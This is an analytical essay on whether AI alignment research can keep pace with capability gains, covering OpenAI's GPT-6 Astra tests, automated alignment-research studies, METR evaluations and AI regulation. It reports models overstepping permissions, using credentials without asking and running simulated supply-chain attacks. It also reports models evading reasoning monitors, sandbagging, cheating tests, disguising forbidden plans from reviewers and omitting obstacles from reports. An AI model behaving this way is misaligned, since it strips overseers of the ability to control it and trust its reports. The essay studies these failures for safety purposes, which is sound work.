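OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, and says it did not create training exercises aimed at the third. The gains in those rows are therefore some evidence that good behavior carried over to unfamiliar situations. These gains shrink as the tests get closer to ordinary work. Across the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, so the rate only about halved. OpenAI's examples include Astra using a credential without asking, weakening a safeguard on software releases, bypassing access controls, and giving an automated helper more permissions than it needed. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

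AISI based its test on recent incidents in which models had attacked real software projects. It placed each model in a simulation of a hard cybersecurity test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every system the model touched, so no one could be harmed. AISI switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking cyberattacks and counted completed supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates in the table, along with a rate of zero for the older GPT-5.5.

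OpenAI's system card gives different figures from AISI's work. The behavior occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The two sets of figures probably come from different conditions, so comparisons are safest within each set. The clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, which suggests that Astra was mostly treating silence as permission. In a group of runs that AISI had picked as likely to provoke the behavior, Astra thought about scope every time and often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked for permission first, which neither older model did, but sometimes took an automated reply as approval even after noting that it was probably automated.

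Two things could make Astra look worse than it is. Completing an attack takes skill, so GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect a lack of ability. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It thinks the behavior could occur outside a simulation, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described real surroundings as fake before acting outside their permitted limits.

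OpenAI was testing mainly for failures it had already seen, and those became much rarer in one generation. A new scenario that tested the same basic duty, staying within the assignment, then produced a worse result than before. This is the hardest result so far to reconcile with the hope that alignment research matures automatically as models improve. AISI described spotting failures that no earlier model has shown as an "urgent and open technical question".

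### Better models are harder to watch

OpenAI's tests of Astra support Pachocki's warning about monitoring written reasoning. The company reported a substantial decrease in how often Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehavior. When researchers told the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally got past monitors that relied on the reasoning alone. It could also deliberately underperform without being caught when researchers asked it to. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can finish that way may have grown about tenfold.

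Astra's control over its own reasoning grew during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), unlike in earlier models, and OpenAI has not found the cause. The company is fairly confident that directly grading the reasoning did not cause this, and it has ruled out the model's architecture. If later generations decline in the same way, it expects soon to have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior.

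A monitor that sees only a model's actions can still flag many highly destructive ones, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Subtler failures are harder to detect. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions alone won't show whether it did so on purpose or made an honest mistake.

The trend continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. He thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix this and that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. OpenAI says it is looking for ways to reverse the trend and for substitutes, such as reading a model's internal activity directly.

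### What a two-month delay achieved

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, partly to strengthen its alignment training. Altman said at the time that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

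In late September OpenAI went further and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's complaints that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Someone could take this as proof that alignment research was not ready for the systems it had to handle. It also shows tests catching a problem and a company accepting a delay because of it.

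GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This problem resembles the second complaint about the model OpenAI had held back. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the newer model is less safe, since tests become more misleading as models improve, and a more capable model needs to behave better to be equally safe.

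Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose over about the same period, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A single step on a verbal scale is weak evidence. The newer model may have been less well behaved or more capable, or Anthropic may have become more cautious about its own judgments.

### Measuring the rate

To separate the effect of time from the effect of better models, researchers would need to measure how quickly known failures decline with each month of work on the same model and with each new generation. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 40 percent of trials. If a year's work on that model cuts the rate to 10 percent, while a new generation without the extra work still fails 40 percent of the time, then a slower schedule would make AI safer. If the year's work achieves little but the new generation fails only 10 percent of the time,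 slowing development would mostly postpone the improvement, and it would be better to build the new model and then delay its release while researchers study it.

Companies normally spend the months between models building the next one, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of a better model. A forced delay is a rare chance to do so. OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 through the same tests and publish both sets of scores, which would show what nearly two months of extra work achieved between models of almost the same generation. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 doesn't show this, because GPT-6.2 is also more capable.

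Measures of alignment progress should include both the number of new failures and the rate at which old ones disappear. If each generation of models brings three new kinds of misbehavior and researchers fix two before the next generation arrives, the backlog grows even if every known failure is getting rarer.

A similar measure already exists for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safety rules. AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, though every system it tested was still vulnerable, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But this measures how well a company's defenses hold up against people, and a model with dangerous goals of its own could score well.

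Alignment needs a series like that, and it is harder to build. OpenAI tracks fixed tests across model generations, but says that a setting that seemed realistic to one model may be obviously artificial to the next. Surprisingly, the resulting error can make models look less careful than they are. In OpenAI's research, models that think a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may rank models correctly while getting the actual rates wrong. A trustworthy series would need scenarios that no model had met in training, and regular comparisons with the same models' behavior in real use.

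In Bostrom's models, very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching early, and the longest delays make sense at rates in between.

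## Can AI systems do the alignment research in time?

The technical safety field gains fewer than 30 people in the time it takes OpenAI to replace its flagship model. Training researchers takes longer than copying software. If AI agents could do alignment research as well as people, a company could run as many of them as its computers allowed, starting the week it built the first. Even a short timeline could then include years' worth of research, so the early arrival of advanced AI would no longer mean that alignment research wasn't ready.

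Carlsmith set out the case for using AI to do alignment research in two essays in 2025. The first described two feedback loops, one in which more capable AI speeds up work on AI capabilities and one in which it speeds up the work of handling AI safely. The scenarios that scare him most are those in which the first loop takes off while safety still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. The second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, proposed an intermediate target called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks building this would be much easier for people than working out by themselves how to align a superintelligence, and the AI could then help with the rest.

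### Counting the months

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away at today's pace of research. If AI agents make capability research ten times as fast, that level arrives in 2.4 months. The amount of alignment research finished by then depends on how much the agents speed up alignment research too.

| | Capability work | Safety work | Months until the dangerous level | Safety research done, in months at today's pace |
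|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1× | 1× | 24 | 24 |
| Both speed up equally | 10× | 10× | 2.4 | 24 |
| Safety lags | 10× | 3× | 2.4 | 7.2 |

The last column is 24 multiplied by the safety speed-up and divided by the capability speed-up, so only the ratio between them matters. If both are tenfold, the takeoff is very fast but includes as much safety research as it would without automation. If safety work speeds up only threefold while capability work still speeds up tenfold, 70 percent of that research doesn't happen in time. Developers could recover it by also limiting capability work to three times today's pace, so that the same advance takes 8 months.

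Safety work might lag because its results are harder to check. Imagine an alignment project that takes 100 hours, 26 of which people spend judging whether the result means what it seems to mean. If agents do the other 74 hours of work ten times as fast, the project still takes 33.4 hours, which is only about three times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it less than four times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

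Code review slows capability work too, so the ratio falls only if capability research is easier to check than alignment research. A commenter on the forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that it is, because capability eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue and a company can retry a failed experiment, whereas alignment depends on human judgments that may be wrong.

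Speeding up safety and capability work equally would not cancel the effect of an early start to automation. If automation begins in 2028 instead of 2035, alignment researchers lose 84 months of work, at today's pace, that they would have done beforehand. A tenfold workforce could make that up in 8.4 months and a threefold one in 28, but only if capability work stopped in the meantime. If it continued, safety work would have to speed up 4.5 times as much as capability work, so that the takeoff contained 108 months of safety research instead of the 24 it would contain with equal speed-ups. Automation could plausibly let safety research keep pace with a fast takeoff, but making up the lost years as well would be much harder.

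### Ten failures that come with a score

The best evidence that agents can do some of this work is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from a fellowship program at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

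Four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The copies could read one another's scores and code. A monitoring model read the code first and rejected methods that trained on benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

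A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time and training raised that to 70, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so it is hard for a method to score well by overfitting a single test.

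Anthropic reports that the winning methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios meant to provoke misbehavior in another. The trained models behaved more safely in almost every comparison.

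To limit side effects, the rules disqualified any method that significantly hurt the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Instruction-following still fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They passed because the tests were too small to tell a drop of that size from noise.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

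Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison between the agents and the human researchers. The researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it scored, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and revised them as scores came in. The agents' figure is also the highest of those 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

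Anthropic instead thinks the result supports a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find. This arrangement has a cost advantage, since an agent used about $4 of computing per hour, while the researchers earned $150.

In a fairer comparison from the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents could develop or abandon, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests expert guidance adds little on problems like these, perhaps because the agents had already read the experts' papers. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed were versions of one published technique.

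The study also tried using one model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what automated alignment would have to do. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap, close to the 72 percent that the released Opus 4.8 reached after the full process. This result is limited evidence because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly, so Petri could not also serve as an independent test. The stronger model was also barely stronger, since the two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

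This was the third such result in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. IFP, a US think tank, reports that the agents scored 97 percent on a measure of improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time scored 23 percent.

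### Two questions that don't

Opus 4.8 did much worse in the other large study of the summer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the agent without a benchmark it could use to check its progress. They gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

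The agent did all the engineering except for one software bug, which people had to patch. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments on its own. In a survey before the runs, nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

The research itself was poor. The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agent started with sensible ideas, similar to ones the researchers had tried themselves, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that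 no useful signal existed.

The agent received good criticism but couldn't use it. Kirgis and colleagues gave it access to AI reviewers, and its own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the flaws that the human graders considered fatal, mixed in with minor complaints. The agent responded by adding caveats to its claims but didn't change the research design. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could become a training signal and drive fast progress. They can't tell whether theirs is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

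Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, were already known for the view that AI will change the world slowly, although the other contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Both models now have stronger successors, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on newer models.

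Carlsmith's second essay helps reconcile the two studies by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was sound and what it shows, and new experiments gradually settle the matter. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or much forecasting, people can only think and argue. Alignment includes all three kinds. Chen and colleagues tested the first, Kirgis and colleagues tested the second, and neither tested the third. Carlsmith worries most about the third because people are worst at evaluating it, though he says it isn't yet clear that it will be much harder to automate in practice.

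### The companies' own figures

AI companies report much more automation than either study tested, but they measure it themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

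An agent's workday is less valuable than a person's, though, and high-level planning still made up a very small share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with figures like these. Its numbers also don't separate alignment research from other work. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, a comparison that suggests the model still needs a supervisor.

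Anthropic also published an equivalent, its R&D Automation Index, in September. The index put the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating.

Outsiders can partly check the capability side of the ratio. IFP noted that independent benchmarks run by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August. METR's later report on Anthropic found a speed-up of 1.9 times and attributed most of it to AI. There seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research at any company, so nobody yet knows whether the ratio in the example is closer to one or to a third.

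### Results that nobody can verify

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that AI agents will produce results people can rely on, even if the agents are honest. They worry about the point when a company must combine everything it knows into one estimate of how likely its next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. If the research contains errors that nobody notices, the company deploys a misaligned model believing it is safe, whereas if the research had failed outright, the company would know it had no solution and could stop.

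They argue that these errors are likely because many steps in alignment research have no clear standard of success and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't release a powerful model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they test substitutes, such as honesty benchmarks or smaller models trained to misbehave, and then have to decide what the results imply about the powerful model.

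Combining the evidence is also hard, because studies can share a flawed assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If they were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. But if they all rested on one assumption that had a 5 percent chance of being false, and would all miss the model if it were, the chance would be at least 5 percent. Treating such studies as independent is the same mistake people make when they multiply the probabilities of the premises in the catastrophe argument as if those were independent. Human research has this problem too, but AI agents that are copies of one model, with the same training data, probably share more blind spots than people do.

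Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves those they miss. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make, such as an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. More obvious failures are already common. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

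Carlsmith replies that companies can start with the research that people can check. He thinks most of the work needed to reach an alignment MVP is experimental, and that humanity has a good record of evaluating experiments. Companies could then use large numbers of AI agents to improve the methods for checking everything else. For instance, they could exclude recent string theory results from an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with its help. If so, the same method might help people judge alignment research they couldn't evaluate on their own. He also expects market demand to help, because businesses want AI to do many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate.

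That reply covers the individual results better than the final estimate. Carlsmith grants that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI, such as debate between two models, have no good way to handle correlated evidence. Chen and colleagues avoided the difficulty by choosing failures that have benchmarks, partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix worked. They don't claim that their results extend to harder questions, which they expect to slow progress. A failure that appears only after days of agent work takes many long runs to observe, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

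### Research by models that nobody fully trusts

An agent with its own goals could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Chen and colleagues looked for milder misconduct and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of the 39, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. That may not last, since the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra reveals misbehavior much less often than its predecessor's did.

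Companies may also fail to notice that a model is unfit for alignment research. After its models broke into outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. Using many agents together speeds up automated research but may also make its results less aligned. An Anthropic study of AI organizations found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

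Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful alignment research from AI systems despite the risk of scheming. The first AI systems capable of doing this research may not be schemers. If they are, people may be able to detect and prevent the scheming. If that fails, people could still get useful work from schemers by confining them and accepting only results that pass thorough checks. He says this prospect "should scare us", and he would rely on it only long enough to produce models that are not schemers.

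His first option is more likely on short timelines. If the first AI that can do all this work arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's models in its design and training, and in 2025 he thought those models were quite unlikely to be scheming. An early date therefore makes one premise less likely and others more likely, as it does in Forethought's argument that today's models learn human values from human writing. But his argument depends on current models being trustworthy, and the incidents of 2026 have weakened that assumption, although breaking out of a test falls far short of plotting for power.

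### How long the useful period lasts

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do expert alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. Somebody will therefore probably have an AI that can do this research before any irreversible loss of control. How early they have it affects the outcome as much as checking its work does.

In the example above, agents could do alignment research from the first day. Suppose instead that they can do only capability research until capability is three quarters of the way to the dangerous level. Capability work still takes 2.4 months. People do the alignment research at today's pace for the first 1.8 months, and agents do it ten times as fast for the last 0.6 months. This adds up to 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 months of research at today's pace, hardly more than in the case where alignment research was three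 times as fast throughout.

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect this order. Companies may put off automating other sciences, and developing the harder evaluation methods those sciences need, because automating AI development pays better. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

But some of the work can start before there is an expert-level agent. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI were using models to interpret other models and spot misuse even before coding agents took off in late 2025. In the example, if agents doubled the pace of safety work during the first 1.8 months, the total would rise from 7.8 to 9.6 months. One extra month at the end, with agents speeding up safety work tenfold and capability work on hold, would add ten months. That is why Carlsmith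 still calls slowing down extremely important, even though he wants automation partly because he doubts the world will manage a long pause. He thinks trying to do all the research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

### Who gets the extra labor

A company that can automate both safety and capabilities research decides how much of each to do. If its total research labor grows tenfold while the share that goes to safety falls from 10 percent to 3 percent, safety labor grows only threefold. The bad case in the example then happens even if every result is easy to check.

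OpenAI reported that in the week after it tightened security on work with Astra on August 7, the computing power it gave to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. OpenAI didn't say how much of the new work concerned safety, but it concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Limiting dangerous capability work will not by itself produce more alignment research, which is the reason for rules like the AI Futures Project's 25 percent minimum. IFP would attach incentives to such limits, but would let companies use the freed resources to serve customers instead.

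Alignment experiments are often cheap. Carlsmith notes that many need much less computing power than capability experiments do. In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents working for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would have cost $960 per failure, plus the cost of the chips that trained the small models. A company could easily afford thousands of such searches. The research would cost much more if scheming turned out to start in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, because researchers would have to repeat that stage many times to find out how to prevent it.

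People who can judge the results may be the scarcer resource. OpenAI's agents still often need a person to step in on longer tasks, and the staff who can do that for alignment research are the same people a company needs to oversee its next model. OpenAI says it is working to scale safety alongside capability but "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

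## Can evaluators and governments keep up with faster progress?

If a company's alignment work fails, evaluators and governments are the next check on a bad release. Short timelines make that check more likely to fail only if these institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances.

### How long a good test lasts

The best-known outside measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. To find where the curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs tasks so long that even the best models often fail them.

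By 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On May 8, 99 days later, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

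Time-horizon estimates become unreliable even before they reach the limit of what the tests can measure. For most tasks of eight hours or more, METR had only estimated how long a person would take. In March, METR (2026) found that errors in task lengths probably inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting them might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

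In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its horizon depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
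| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but this outside evaluation relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 196 days after its warning. OpenAI had released two flagship models in the meantime. The update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more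 open-ended ones.

Adding longer tasks would help evaluators keep up for only a limited time. If AI time horizons double every four months, raising the longest measurable horizon tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, would cover 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress. If progress runs twice as fast, it would cover less than seven months. A 160-hour task also takes a person four working weeks, and METR would like several people to try each one. The next tenfold extension would need tasks that take about ten working months and would add at most another 13 months.

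Something similar happened in mathematics. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems. The best initial score was about 5 percent. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated in September 2026, about 14 months after releasing it.

Tasks that depend on judgment take longer to automate. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam finds a similar gap inside companies, where AI can complete real research tasks with 80 percent reliability only up to a length that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

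Messier tests could therefore stay useful for longer, but people have to grade them. The result on test design also weakens the hope that AI will help evaluators keep up. If agents speed up model building but can't yet design a useful test, each advance in AI helps the companies more than it helps the people checking them.

### What a clean result is worth

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which weakens even tests that no model has saturated. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and GPT-6 Astra later did the same.

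METR found Sol's open misbehavior reassuring because, if OpenAI could catch a model cheating and hiding it, the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then misbehaved less than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests. METR had already written that the absence of such evasion was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

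Most pre-release checks are much shallower than that. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access and tested the model on five tasks. Its summary did not cover alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. For Sol, a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

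The investigation of AI research at Anthropic went much deeper. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The extra depth seems to have mattered. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. He added that the estimate rises when it includes models Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, which an evaluator testing only public models would miss.

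An investigation at that depth would take eleven weeks, or 77 days, and OpenAI replaced its flagship model in 75. An evaluator who started on release day would finish at about the time the next model came out. But the work needs few people. Repeating it at five companies every quarter would take about 20 researchers. Even if each investigation needed twice as many people, a modest public agency could afford it.

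Getting access is harder for evaluators. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access like an employee's, but Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy. Anthropic also decided which evidence to redact, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and share its broadest conclusions about risk.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals saw the same weakness. One argued that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then restrict access once an audit would delay training. Another replied that banking solved this problem decades ago, because bank examiners have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced.

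Personal ties also complicate the arrangement. One co-author of the METR report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone in that position must step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends who work at them.

### Laws against forecasts

Some laws will be in force when AI might first automate AI research, but others will come too late or cover something else.

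| Rule | Applies from | Bearing on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers must publish a safety framework that covers models they use internally |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | Little, since they concern uses such as hiring and credit |
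| Illinois audit requirement | 2028 | Adds an outside check on developers |
| EU duties for high-risk products | August 2028 | Little, since they concern products such as medical devices |

Lifland and colleagues' dates for the superhuman AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. If the earliest date is right, the EU powers and New York's law will be in force by then, but the Illinois audits won't be. In a simple METR forecast that IFP cites, AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. By then, every rule in the table would have applied for more than three years.

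The laws' contents may be a bigger problem than their timing. IFP found that neither New York's law nor California's SB 53 requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

Two bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can substantially speed up AI research.

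Laws like the EU's AI Act usually take years. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the rest. The powers to enforce those rules took effect five years and four months after the proposal, and the first duties for high-risk AI systems will apply six years and eight months after it.

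One of the AI Futures Project's commenters estimated that a US agency needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, because it has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. Companies can then sue. The commenter expected the whole process to take four to six years if Congress first has to pass a law and fund an agency to enforce it. These estimates are unofficial, and one of the examples is too optimistic. The commenter gave 15 months for Dodd-Frank, the US banking reform, but the president signed it 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

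If horizons double every four months, they will double three to six times during a rule-making of 12 to 24 months. If an agency began drafting a rule when models could handle 16-hour tasks, models would be handling tasks of 128 to about 1,000 hours, or three weeks to six months of work, when the rule took effect. A rule that named a particular test or ability would be out of date by then, but one that gave inspectors the right to enter a company and read its records would still apply.

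The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make companies slow down with almost no preparation. One commenter doubted this because no existing law mentions training runs or limits on AI capability. The laws most likely to apply are an emergency economic law, which the Supreme Court recently declined to extend to peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to increase factory production.

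Another commenter replied that Congress passed laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic, and that presidents often act without clear legal authority. The second point has some support: The Decoder reported during the summer that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5. A government that acts this way can keep up with almost any technology, but officials can drop a restriction as quickly as they impose it, and companies can't plan around it.

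Governments may also have less catching up to do than METR's result suggests. OpenAI reported in November that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR disagrees, and most of its evidence is private. If OpenAI's experience is typical, the trend evaluators have to keep up with is still fast but has not doubled in speed.

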